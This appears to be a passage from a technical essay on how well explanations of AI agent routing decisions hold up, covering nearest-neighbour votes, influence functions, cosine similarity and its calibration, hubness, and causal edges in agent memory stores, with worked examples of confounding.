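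However, the version that did well, with $k = 100$, is the hardest to explain briefly, because an exact explanation contains a hundred cases. With $k = 10$ the router's average score falls to 49.23, and its score on one benchmark was 39.67, below random choice. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, removing one of the hundred cases can move a model's average by at most about 0.01, so leave-one-out will rarely show that a single case matters. An accurate short explanation would report the averages over the hundred neighbours for the chosen model and its closest rival. It could add one or two cases if they are labelled as illustrations.

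Later comparisons agree with Li's main result. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best method averaged 77.01% correct and the nearest-neighbour router 76.95%, and their tests among the top five methods found no significant differences. They then increased the training data more than tenfold, to about 300,000 queries, and retrained eight of the routers end to end with a larger embedding model. Those eight averaged 69.38% on the benchmark used for this experiment, and a nearest-neighbour router with the same extra data matched them without that retraining.

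*LLMRouterBench* (2026) also reports that most routing methods perform alike, and that several, including commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives averages from that benchmark: 71.94 for the best router, 68.01 for the best single model used on every query, and 91.64 for an oracle that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. The oracle beats the best single model by about 24 points, and the best router beats it by about 4.

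Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to routers, including nearest-neighbour ones, mostly learning which models are strong in general. The routers pick much the same models on hard queries as on all queries, although the models that can answer the hard ones are spread more evenly across the pool. If a company's router behaves this way, the backend agent may win the vote on the complaint about suspended users because it wins most votes. The five cited cases did decide the vote, but five random cases might have produced the same choice. An engineer can check by rerunning the vote with random cases. If the backend agent keeps winning, the similarity of the cited tasks contributed little, and the accurate explanation is that this agent has the best record overall.

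Lu and colleagues also found that leading routers with nearly equal accuracy can choose different models on up to 70% of a benchmark's queries. Compared with the others, each router gains about as many correct answers as it loses. A well-matched set of cases can make an assignment look like the only sensible one even when an equally good router would have chosen another model.

These results may not carry over to a company's own store of past tasks. In the new benchmark that Lu and colleagues built, all nine models attempted every stored query, so they can be compared on the same task. A company's store usually holds results only for the agent that got the job. An agent that received most of the past tasks will therefore have most of the votes, even if another would have done better on them.

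*Routesplain* (Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared its own interpretable router with three others on software tasks and reported that it equalled or beat all three. One of the three was a nearest-neighbour router, which the paper classes as a black box. That description fits the router's embeddings but not its vote among neighbours.

### Finding cases for a network that doesn't vote

Developers can attach cases to the decisions of a router that uses a trained neural network, even though the network has no votes to report. Researchers have studied ways to make those cases reflect the network's behaviour, and Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny named one family of these methods "twin systems". *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019) describes the usual form, in which a neural network and a case-based system work from the same dataset. The network makes the prediction.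 The case-based system then searches for similar cases using the network's feature weights, which measure how much each property of the input counts. If the network gives great weight to access rights and little to wording, the case-based system will retrieve cases about access rights even when their wording is different.

The twin improves on the keyword router with its separate search program, because the twin's search at least uses something from the model that made the decision. But here too, deleting a cited case changes only the explanation, so leave-one-out gives zero for every case the twin could cite. The citation can support a weaker claim, that the network treats the new task much as it treats the cited one.

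A developer can partly test the weaker claim by letting the twin vote and counting how often its choice matches the network's. High agreement would be encouraging, but two systems can choose the same answer for different reasons. A high average can also hide disagreement on surprising assignments, which are the ones operators mostly ask about.

Twins are easy to confuse with systems in which the cases do decide the outcome. Keane and Kenny's survey, *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), examined 90 articles on combinations of the two techniques that mentioned explanation. Only 34 of them, describing 21 distinct systems, involved true twins. Most of the others used a network to compute features or weights and then let the nearest neighbours make the prediction. In those systems a cited case can count towards the prediction. A product described only as one that "combines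 neural networks with similar past cases" could be either kind.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) widens the definition to include two kinds of explanation that make more definite claims, and illustrates them with images of handwritten digits. A counterfactual explanation shows how an 8 that the network misread as a 3 would have to change before the network read it as an 8. A semi-factual explanation shows changes to a 9 that would not alter the answer. Anyone can check either claim by running the network on the altered image. The router's equivalent would describe an altered task, for example "the network would have chosen the security agent if the complaint had mentioned a stolen password". That says more about the network's decision than a neighbour from its training data does, but it cites a hypothetical case instead of a real one.

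### Estimating the effect of a training example

Past cases can also affect a neural network's choice through its training data, since the network might have chosen differently without them. The direct test is to remove the case, retrain the network and compare the choices. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation, because each example requires a new training run. Influence functions estimate the result from the already trained network.

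Suppose a router predicts an agent's success rate by averaging five past outcomes, three successes and two failures, which gives 0.6. Removing one success would lower the average to 2/4, or 0.5, a fall of 0.10. An influence function estimates this fall by calculating how fast the prediction changes when that success is given slightly less weight, then assuming the same rate of change until its weight reaches zero. The estimated fall is (1 − 0.6)/5, or 0.08. The gap between the estimated and actual falls shrinks as the number of outcomes grows.

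For a network with many parameters the estimate is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z')^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*, z),$$

where $z$ is the training example, $z'$ the new task, $\theta^*$ the trained parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a measure of error. Reading from the right, the last gradient gives the direction in which the example pulled the parameters. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around $\theta^*$, and its inverse converts the pull into an estimated shift in the parameters. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the error on the new task. A large positive value means that the error would rise without the example. A router's developers could then cite the stored cases with the highest values.

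*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains why the formula is less justified for neural networks than for an average. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Developers often stop training earlier, and the loss around the final parameters may be flat or curve downward. The usual fixes make the formula computable, but it then no longer estimates the effect of removing a training example and retraining. For large models, the Hessian is also too big to invert, so researchers have to approximate it.

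Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such approximations on small language models. They separated out all the training text that contained a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model with that text and another without it. If only the first model learned the property, they knew which text was responsible and could check whether it received high influence scores. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and how often they did varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation. Sindlinger and colleagues also report two earlier results by other groups. In one, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents only 30–55% of the time. In the other, a standard keyword search was better than the influence method at finding documents that stated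 the fact.

A retrieval test like this can show that a cited example is on the right subject, but not whether removing it would change the output. Testing that by experiment takes a lot of work. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of only 1,024 and repeated everything with 50 random seeds (starting points for training), which took 2,550 training runs.

They needed so many seeds because retraining is noisy. Training the same network twice on the same data gives somewhat different results, and removing an example can have a small effect in comparison. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise in models retrained on random subsets of their data. For an image classifier, the random seed caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. For two language tasks, the ratios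 were 0.19 and 0.39.

These ratios affect how to read published scores for influence methods. The standard score is the correlation between a method's predictions and the results of retraining. Vary and colleagues show that noise divides this correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is here the noise ratio and $R$ the number of retrainings per subset. At a ratio of 3.43, a method that predicted the average effect perfectly would score about 0.48 with one retraining and 0.77 with five. Some low scores therefore reflect noise in the retraining results more than a bad method, and Vary and colleagues offer a correction. The noise is also a problem for explanations, because if two retrainings without a case can give different choices, the claim that the case decided the outcome is at best a claim about probabilities.

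Different attribution methods can also produce different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method whose results support a claim. A vendor could do the same with routing explanations by trying several methods and showing customers the most persuasive cases.

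Most of this evidence comes from language models and image classifiers, which are far larger than many routers need to be. The router that Štorek and colleagues built has 462,000 parameters and takes about a minute to retrain on one graphics processor. Retraining it without each of five cited cases in turn, with ten seeds for each version and ten for the full data, would take about an hour, so an engineer has little reason to estimate the effect of a case in a router of that size instead of measuring it.

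Even this measurement has a limit if the router learns from its own decisions. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that in such systems, changing one record can alter the data that arrives later. Without case 212, the router might have sent the next login problem to agent A, and the store might now hold a run of agent A's successes. If an engineer deletes case 212 today and retrains the router, all the later records that case 212 influenced remain. The result shows how much the router now depends on that one record, but not what it would have chosen if agent B had never handled the case.

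## Similarity scores: what the number measures

Removing a case from a vote shows whether the case affected the choice, but not why it had a vote at all. In a nearest-neighbour router, a case votes because its similarity score was high enough. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when each is drawn as an arrow from the origin:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

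The similarity score is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. A score of 0.91 means an angle of about 24 degrees.

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the embeddings, so (1, 1) and (10, 10) have a cosine of 1. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) describes this as the idea behind the measure, since only the angle is supposed to matter. The formula also combines all the coordinates into one number, so the score doesn't show which properties two texts share.

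A few words that reverse the meaning of a text may barely change the score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding. In one, money "may be available", and in the other, it "may very well be available". Their cosine was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. A record that agent B's repair stopped the time-outs could score almost the same as a record that it didn't.

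How common a word is can affect the score. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) includes a regression on 2,710 pairs, each made up of two uses of a word in the same sense. The cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of the word's frequency, so a word a thousand times as common would score about 0.1 lower with no difference in meaning.

### The same score in different models

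A score of 0.91 isn't a probability, because the formula doesn't involve chance or outcomes. It may not be high either, because typical scores differ between models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts in 19 models. The average was 0.018 for a small MiniLM model, 0.696 for E5-large and 0.996 for GPT-2, an older language model that wasn't trained to compare texts. A cosine of 0.91 would be far above the average for MiniLM, moderately above it for E5-large and below it for GPT-2.

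A high average similarity score doesn't by itself make a model bad at ranking texts. Parupudi found that cosine does poorly when a few directions hold much of the variation between embeddings. In GPT-2, one of the 768 coordinates holds 41% of the variance and dominates almost every dot product. On the nine models with this problem, a measure that compares the rank order of the coordinates agreed better with human labels than cosine did, by 0.053 in rank correlation. On the other ten, including E5-large, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin.

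*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedding models on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings rescaled to 0 to 1. All six models ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did. But pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.70 to 0.76 for three of the models and about 0.2 for two others. If a company changed its router's embedding model and kept the old minimum score, the router could start citing cases that have little to do with the task.

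Calibration gives a score a meaning by fitting a function from the raw cosine to something known. One of Tacheny's functions is

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to 5,749 other rated pairs, separately for each model. The table shows what a cutoff of 0.8 does before and after this step for four of the models. "Truly similar" means that people rated the pair at least 0.8.

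| Model | Pairs with a raw cosine of at least 0.8 | Truly similar among them | Truly similar among pairs with a calibrated score of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

The calibration function always increases, so it changes the printed number but not which cases are nearest. That number depends on the ratings used for calibration. On two datasets whose raters followed different instructions, the calibrated scores were too low, and for three of the six models they were further from the ratings than the raw cosines were.

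Tacheny also warns that the calibrated score estimates a human rating of similarity, not the probability that a stored answer is correct. To show a probability of success, a router's developers would have to calibrate the score against outcomes. They could collect past matches, record whether the agent from the stored case also succeeded on the new task, and fit a curve to those results.

A system called vCache does something close to this. It stores answers from a language model and reuses them for similar prompts. As *MVR-cache* (2026) describes it, vCache estimates the probability that the stored answer matches what the language model would give now:

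$$\Pr(\text{match} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(s - t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the score at which the probability reaches one half, and $\gamma$ is the steepness of the curve. vCache fits both to the results for each stored prompt. If $\gamma = 40$ for two prompts, with $t = 0.85$ for the first and $t = 0.93$ for the second, a score of 0.91 means a 92% chance of a match for the first and a 31% chance for the second.

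A reused answer can match the language model's answer and still be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this kind on tasks where the language models were right only 8–38% of the time, and between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong. A router calibrated on whether the same agent got the job again, instead of whether the agent succeeded, would have the same flaw.

Calibration also can't correct a wrong ranking. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) considers a stored answer that is right for one question and wrong for another. If the other question scores at least as high, every cutoff that accepts the right match also accepts the wrong one. Calibrating with an increasing function preserves the order of the scores, so the wrong match never gets a lower probability than the right one. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports an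 extreme case with shopping requests that had the same form but named different items. Every answer that a similarity-based cache reused was wrong. Support tickets written from a template could cause the same problem if they differ only in an error code.

### Rescaling embeddings without changing a prediction

For some models, training doesn't determine the cosines between embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a type of recommender system that gives each user and each item an embedding and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two embeddings. Developers often compute cosines between items to find similar ones, although training never compared two items directly.

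Take three items with embeddings $q = (1, 1)$, $a = (2, 1)$ and $b = (1, 2)$, and a user with embedding $(3, 1)$. The user's predicted interest is 4 for $q$, 7 for $a$ and 5 for $b$. Now triple the first coordinate of every item and divide the first coordinate of every user by three. The user becomes $(1, 1)$, and the three predictions are still 4, 7 and 5. But the cosines between items change:

| Item embeddings | $q$ | $a$ | $b$ | $\cos(q, a)$ | $\cos(q, b)$ |
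|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| First coordinate tripled | (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (3, 2) | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| Second coordinate tripled | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 6) | 0.965 | 0.988 |

Items $a$ and $b$ start out equally similar to $q$, but a scaling that changes no prediction can make either one closer. A router could have this problem if its developers trained it to predict success from the dot product of a task embedding and an agent embedding, then reused the task embeddings to look up similar tasks. It might cite $a$ as the closest case only because of the scaling that training happened to produce.

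The penalty that developers add to discourage large numbers in the model determines whether training leaves the embeddings free to be rescaled. Steck and colleagues describe a model that approximates a table $X$ of users and items by $XAB^\top$. Replacing $A$ with $AD$ and $B$ with $BD^{-1}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors, leaves the product unchanged. If the penalty applies to the size of $AB^\top$, the penalty is also unchanged, so all these scalings are equally good solutions. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

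If the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately instead of to their product, rescaling the embeddings changes the penalty, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. When the penalty applied to the product, changing the scaling greatly changed which items appeared similar.

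The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. Developers train many text-embedding models in a way that prevents freely rescaling coordinates. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, points out that if training holds every item embedding to length 1, tripling a coordinate breaks the constraint. His proof overlooks special arrangements in which the changes in length cancel out, but varied data should rarely produce them. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the cosine formula already does that.

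The two sides are closer than Bouhsine's title suggests, since Steck and colleagues also propose training on cosine as a remedy. Bouhsine claims more than he proves when he writes that scores from models trained this way reflect genuine relationships in meaning. The constraint makes the cosines definite but doesn't ensure that they measure similarity well. E5-Mistral, one of the models Parupudi tested, had been trained on cosine but still had a few dominant directions, and other measures did better than cosine on it.

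### Cases that match too often and cases the search misses

Even with a well-defined score, a search for similar cases can keep returning the same few. If four tasks sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2 and a fifth sits at the centre, each corner is 1.41 from the centre and at least 2 from the other corners. The central task is therefore the nearest neighbour of all four, although it isn't especially like any of them.

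Hubness is the tendency of some items, called hubs, to appear among the nearest neighbours of very many queries, while other items hardly ever appear. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes much of it to items near the centre of the data, which are closer to everything else. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), the imbalance grows with the number of dimensions, and text embeddings usually have hundreds.

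*GICDM* (2026) measures hubness in image embeddings. In the least affected combination of model and dataset, the most frequent 1% of images appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images never appeared. Without hubness, the most frequent 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and less than 1% of images would never appear. If a store of 1,000 past tasks behaved like those images, ten tasks would appear in more than 20 lists each on average, and 100 would appear in none.

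Text may be less affected by hubs. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) argues that hubs persist under cosine similarity, but that text on many subjects forms separate clusters, so the overall centre may not lie inside any of them. A company's support tickets might cover too few subjects to benefit much from this separation.

A hub can mislead the reader of an explanation because its high score comes partly from its position rather than its similarity to the task. It also influences many routing decisions, which gives whichever agent resolved it an advantage across unrelated tasks. At the other extreme, the most instructive stored case may never appear in a list of neighbours. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) describes a related problem in which popular topics push niche ones out of the results.

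An engineer can look for hubs by counting how often each case has appeared in recent searches. Researchers have devised many corrections, and *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven. If a router uses one that reorders the cases, its explanations should show the corrected score, because the cosine alone no longer determines which cases vote.

Approximate search has the opposite effect and can leave out a case that belongs in the list. If each of the five cases in the vote on suspended users independently had an 85% chance of being found (the recall under RuVector's heaviest compression), the chance of finding all five would be only 44%. The backend agent, which wins the full vote, would win about 71% of the time, and the security agent would win nearly all the rest. These figures are rough because real misses aren't independent, but a recall that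 sounds high can still change a close decision fairly often.

A missed case does not show up in the printed score. To check a disputed assignment, an engineer can compare the task with every record in the store. That may be too slow for routine use but is practical for a single audit.

### When people and networks disagree about likeness

Readers of an explanation usually assume that a high score means a likeness they would recognise. Image recognition offers the clearest tests of this, because anyone can look at the two things being compared. Much of the work concerns ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 under the slogan "this looks like that". To identify a bird, the network

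1. divides the image into regions and computes an embedding for each;
2. compares every region with stored prototypes, each of which is the embedding of a patch from a training image;
3. keeps the highest score for each prototype;
4. combines these scores into a decision about the species.

The explanation shows the prototype patches beside the regions that matched them. Unlike the cases that a twin system finds, these matches enter the computation. For a region $z$ and a prototype $p$, the score is

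$$s(z, p) = \log\left(\frac{\|z - p\| + 1}{\|z - p\| + \epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. The score is near 0 for distant embeddings and can go well above 1 for close ones, so it isn't on the same scale as a cosine.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNets on photographs of 200 bird species. In one experiment, they took correctly classified images and added noise too faint for people to notice, to try to make a prototype that had matched a sensible region, such as the head, match an arbitrary region more strongly. In one example, the noise made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's stomach, and the network still named the right species.

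They then measured how often this worked on 200 images, counting a success if they could move any of the five best-matching prototypes. With one version of the network it worked for 99.5% of the images, and with another for 93.0%. Training on deliberately altered images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

That experiment needed carefully designed noise, but the other used ordinary JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of half the species and left the rest alone. Three networks correctly classified 80–82% of test images treated the same way. On uncompressed versions, accuracy fell to 45–50%, and in the examples shown, the scores of the matching prototypes dropped sharply. The networks had relied partly on the compression traces,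 although their explanations showed parts of birds.

Randomly compressing half of all training images, regardless of species, removed most of the problem. Accuracy on uncompressed images was then 76–78%, although compression still shifted the scores somewhat.

A router could go wrong in the same way if one department's tickets all ended with the same footer. The footer might make the embeddings of those tickets close. The explanation would show two complaints about logins, and a reader would naturally assume the tickets matched because of the logins.

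Later work has had mixed success in making prototypes match what people see. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet mainly learned low-level traits instead of meaningful parts, and that pruning could not reliably remove prototypes that showed background. ProtoPool, a successor, often focused on the background in datasets of closely related classes. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports a method whose prototypes covered the head, wings, tail and legs in two example images, where ProtoPNet had mostly highlighted background. This is encouraging, but two examples are too few to show how often the method succeeds.

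*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes another repair, in which users take a prototype that mixes several concepts and split it into separate ones. On artificial images of birds, accuracy fell as the number of split prototypes grew.

A similarity score doesn't show which shared features produced it. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, notes that when a prototype matches a region of an image, it is unclear whether the colour or the shape was important. Likewise, when a ticket resembles another in both subject and writing style, the score could reflect either or both.

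### What to print beside the score

The record for the login complaint gives case 212 a similarity of 0.87. A more informative version might read:

> Case 212 (agent B): cosine 0.87. Next closest: case 118 (agent A), 0.86. Average for unrelated tasks in this store: 0.70.

The runner-up shows that agent A has an almost equally close case. The average for unrelated tasks shows how much of the 0.87 the embedding model would give to almost any pair. An engineer can estimate this average by scoring a few thousand random pairs from the store, and must repeat this whenever the embedding model changes. Naming the formula would also help, because two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.91 get a score of 0.92 under ruvector-core's conversion if the distance is one minus the cosine, but 0.70 if it is the straight-line distance.

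It is harder to say what the two tasks have in common. Once both vectors are scaled to length 1, their cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. In the original rescaling example, the first coordinate contributes 0.632 to the cosine of 0.949 between $q$ and $a$, and the second contributes 0.316. For $q$ and $b$, these contributions are swapped. The two matches have the same score for different reasons, and a list of the contributions would show this.

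Single coordinates of a text embedding rarely mean anything to a person. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis, a statistical method, to find new axes that are easier to interpret. Each embedding has large values on only a few of these axes. A router could then report that two tasks match mainly on an axis associated with, say, access rights. But the transformation can change the cosine similarities, so this report explains the router's own score only if the router also searches with the transformed embeddings.

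## Causal edges: what a stored link can support

A high similarity score can bring a past case into an explanation, but it doesn't show that the agent's action solved the problem. The causal edge is supposed to show that. In the login record, the edge runs from agent B's repair of the session store to the end of the time-outs. How well the edge supports a causal claim depends mainly on how it came to be recorded, which its label rarely shows.

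### How edges get into the store

A person or a language model can enter a causal edge directly, as in AgentDB, a memory database for AI agents. Pkg Stats' *agentdb*, a copy of the project's README, names Ruflo among its users and lists a tool that adds a causal relationship between two memories. PolicyLayer's *agentdb_causal-edge* lists the same tool in Ruflo, where agents call it to write edges. An edge made this way records that a person or model asserted a cause. An engineer who had studied the server logs might have good grounds for the assertion, but a language model could write the same edge after seeing only a repair and then no messages from users.

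Defaults can make a stored link stronger than anyone intended. pgmnemo, a database extension that stores lessons for agents, keeps causes, replacements and co-occurrences in one table and gives an edge the maximum weight of 1.0 if the user doesn't enter one. In Papez, a memory library for AI assistants, an older option called `related_to` always creates a "caused_by" edge, so a caller who meant only that two notes concern the same subject would store a causal claim. Papez's developers now recommend an option that requires the caller to name the edge type.

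Other systems add edges based on what an agent read. AMFS, a shared memory for agents, logs every entry that an agent reads. When the agent later commits an outcome, such as a successful deployment, AMFS adds an "informed" edge from each entry to the outcome and "co_occurs_with" edges between the entries, according to its *Context Graphs*. An agent that read ten entries would produce ten "informed" edges and, if AMFS links every pair, 45 "co_occurs_with" edges.

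An entry that the agent read and ignored gets the same edge as one that determined its decision. AMFS also raises an edge's evidence count whenever the same link recurs. If agents open a style guide and a checklist before every deployment, the edge between the two will have a count of 200 after 200 deployments, but that count measures only how often agents open both. The call that explains an outcome nevertheless returns the entries as a "causal chain". Like any retrieval log, the record is still useful for ruling out entries as causes.

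Graphonomous, another memory for agents, stores the nodes that informed a decision as "causal parents" and raises their confidence after a success. An irrelevant note would also gain confidence if agents happened to read it before easy tasks.

Edges can also come from counts. A Rust library documented on docs.rs has a "causal graph" module that measures coupling between two items by counting how often they changed together. Such a count has no direction, because A changed with B exactly as often as B changed with A. It also doesn't establish that either change caused the other, since a new release might have changed both.

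Papez creates some links from similarity alone. With local embeddings, it links a new memory to an old one at a cosine similarity of 0.45, although its developers have seen unrelated pairs score about 0.44. The README lists this linking among the sources of causal edges, but the links have the weaker type "related_to". Papez returns each edge with a field that identifies what created it, so an explanation could include that information.

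The best-supported edges are based on comparisons of outcomes. GrowthLoop's *Causal Context Graph*, the documentation of a marketing product, describes links between decisions, experiments and results, and includes the question of what treatment the control group did not receive. Socket's *agentdb* is a copy of an earlier README in which AgentDB's developers claim that its causal memory uses doubly robust estimation, a statistical method for estimating effects from past data. One function takes an experiment's identifier and returns an uplift and a p-value.

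AgentDB's function for adding an edge takes the uplift, confidence, sample size and a "confounder score" from the caller. The README's example enters an uplift of 0.15 and a confidence of 0.92. Those numbers could come from a careful study or from a guess, and the stored edge would look the same. Storing an uplift is better than storing a confidence in the uplift field, as ruvector-core does, but the number still needs a source.

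### Chains that mix causes with other relations

AgentDB can also string edges together. SkillsMP's *agentdb-causal-explain* gives instructions for a tool that starts from an event, such as a failed test, and follows edges backwards. The tool ranks paths by

$$\text{confidence} \times |\text{uplift}|.$$

Each edge's score is its confidence multiplied by the absolute value of its uplift, so a less certain edge can rank higher. An edge with a confidence of 0.9 and an uplift of 0.05 scores 0.045, while one with a confidence of 0.5 and an uplift of 0.20 scores 0.10. Using the absolute value also means that an agent that lowers the success rate by 20 points scores the same as one that raises it by 20 with the same confidence. This makes sense when explaining a failure, as long as the explanation shows the sign of the uplift.

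According to the instructions, a high-uplift edge with a confidence of 0.3 is "gossip, not evidence". With an uplift of 0.6, such an edge would score 0.18 and outrank both others. The tool accepts a minimum confidence, and the 0.5 used in the sample call would exclude this edge. The filter would still let through an incorrect edge if its author had given it a high confidence.

The sample output answers a question about a database migration that failed during a deployment. Its main chain runs as follows:

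1. A new migration skill *supersedes* an older version.
2. The older version *caused* a long-running migration on 50 million rows.
3. The long-running migration *caused* the deployment to fail.

Replacing an old procedure doesn't make it run, so the new skill's place at the head of the chain, where a reader would expect the root cause, doesn't show that it was the root cause. If the older version caused the slow migration, the new skill may have played no part in the failure, or may even have been the fix. A second branch links a company policy to the new skill by "depends-on". This suggests that changing the skill could affect the policy, but not that the policy contributed to the failure. It is also unclear what an uplift would mean for either the replacement or the "depends-on" link.

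*Edge Relations and Causality*, the documentation of another graph system, distinguishes five types of edge: cause, temporal order, dependency, retry and alternative branch. It treats temporal order as weaker than cause because a temporal edge records only the sequence. An explanation built on such a graph could follow only the causal edges and show the others as background.

However, labeling an edge "caused" doesn't show that the causal claim is true. SkillsMP's *agentdb-cypher*, a set of sample database queries for AgentDB, includes one that looks for loops of "caused" edges. If the edges connect single dated events, a loop would make an event one of its own causes, so at least one edge in it must be wrong. Running this query is an easy way to test a store, but a store without loops can still contain many false edges.

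### A log that makes the weaker agent look better

Even an uplift calculated from real outcomes can have the wrong sign. Suppose that a router has sent 100 tasks to each of two agents, with these results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All tasks | 80 of 100 (80%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

Agent B did better than agent A on both easy and hard tasks, but agent A's overall success rate is 21 points higher because the router gave it mostly easy tasks. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both which agent gets a task and whether the task succeeds. A program that compared only the overall rates would wrongly record in an edge that choosing agent A raises success by 0.21.

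To remove the influence of task difficulty, an analyst can estimate how each agent would do on the same mix of tasks. If half the tasks were easy and half were hard, agent A would succeed on 65% and agent B on 72.5%. Agent B now leads by 7.5 points. Wager (2024) covers this method as stratified estimation in *Causal Inference*, a draft textbook.

Pearl's notation separates the two comparisons. $P(\text{success} \mid A)$ is the success rate among the tasks agent A happened to get, which is 80%. $P(\text{success} \mid do(A))$ is the rate if someone overrode the router and gave agent A every task. If difficulty is the only confounder, that rate is 65%. An uplift should compare rates of the second kind.

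An uplift figure also needs a stated baseline. A comment in AgentDB's README defines uplift as $E[y \mid do(x)] - E[y]$, which compares a choice with the average outcome in the log rather than with another option. The log's average is 69.5%, so agent A's uplift would be −4.5 points and agent B's would be +3. Both figures are correct under that definition, but an operator can't tell from either one alone that agent B leads agent A by 7.5 points.

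A low p-value doesn't rule out confounding. A standard test on the totals gives a p-value of about 0.001, because a 21-point gap is unlikely to arise by chance in 200 tasks. The gap is real, but agent A's ability didn't produce it. The log gives only weak evidence for the adjusted lead, which is the relevant number. That lead has a standard error of about 7 points, mostly because agent A tried only 20 hard tasks.

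The same mistake occurs outside routing. KubeDojo's *Causal Inference for ML Practitioners* describes a growth team that wanted to send an email to every customer because those who had already received it left less often. The company had sent it only to people who had logged in during the previous week, who were probably less likely to leave anyway.

A router makes the problem worse when it learns from its own log. Suppose it uses the totals to send the next 100 hard tasks to agent A, which solves 40 of them. Agent B would have solved about 50, or about ten more. Agent A's record is now 120 of 200, or 60%, and agent B's is still 59%, so agent A still ranks first on the totals. Agent B can't correct its record because it no longer gets any work.

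### What would identify the effect

The most direct remedy is to assign some tasks at random. If the router chooses between the agents by coin flip, neither gets easier tasks on average, and the difference in their success rates estimates the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the router would have to give each agent about 600 tasks. About 45 fewer tasks would succeed than if agent B handled them all. A company could reasonably restrict the experiment to tasks where failure does little harm, but the result would then apply only to such tasks.

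Without an experiment, the analyst has to adjust for whatever drove the routing. One way is to predict each agent's success from the properties of a task and average the predictions over all tasks. Another uses the propensity, the probability that a task with given properties goes to agent A, and weights each result by the inverse of the probability of the assignment that occurred. In the example, agent A received 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Each of its easy results therefore counts 1.25 times and each hard result five times:

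$$\frac{72 \times 1.25 + 8 \times 5}{200} = 0.65.$$

This matches the stratified figure. CausalML's *API Reference*, the manual for a library that estimates uplift, warns that one of the library's methods compares raw group means and will be biased unless the user supplies such weights.

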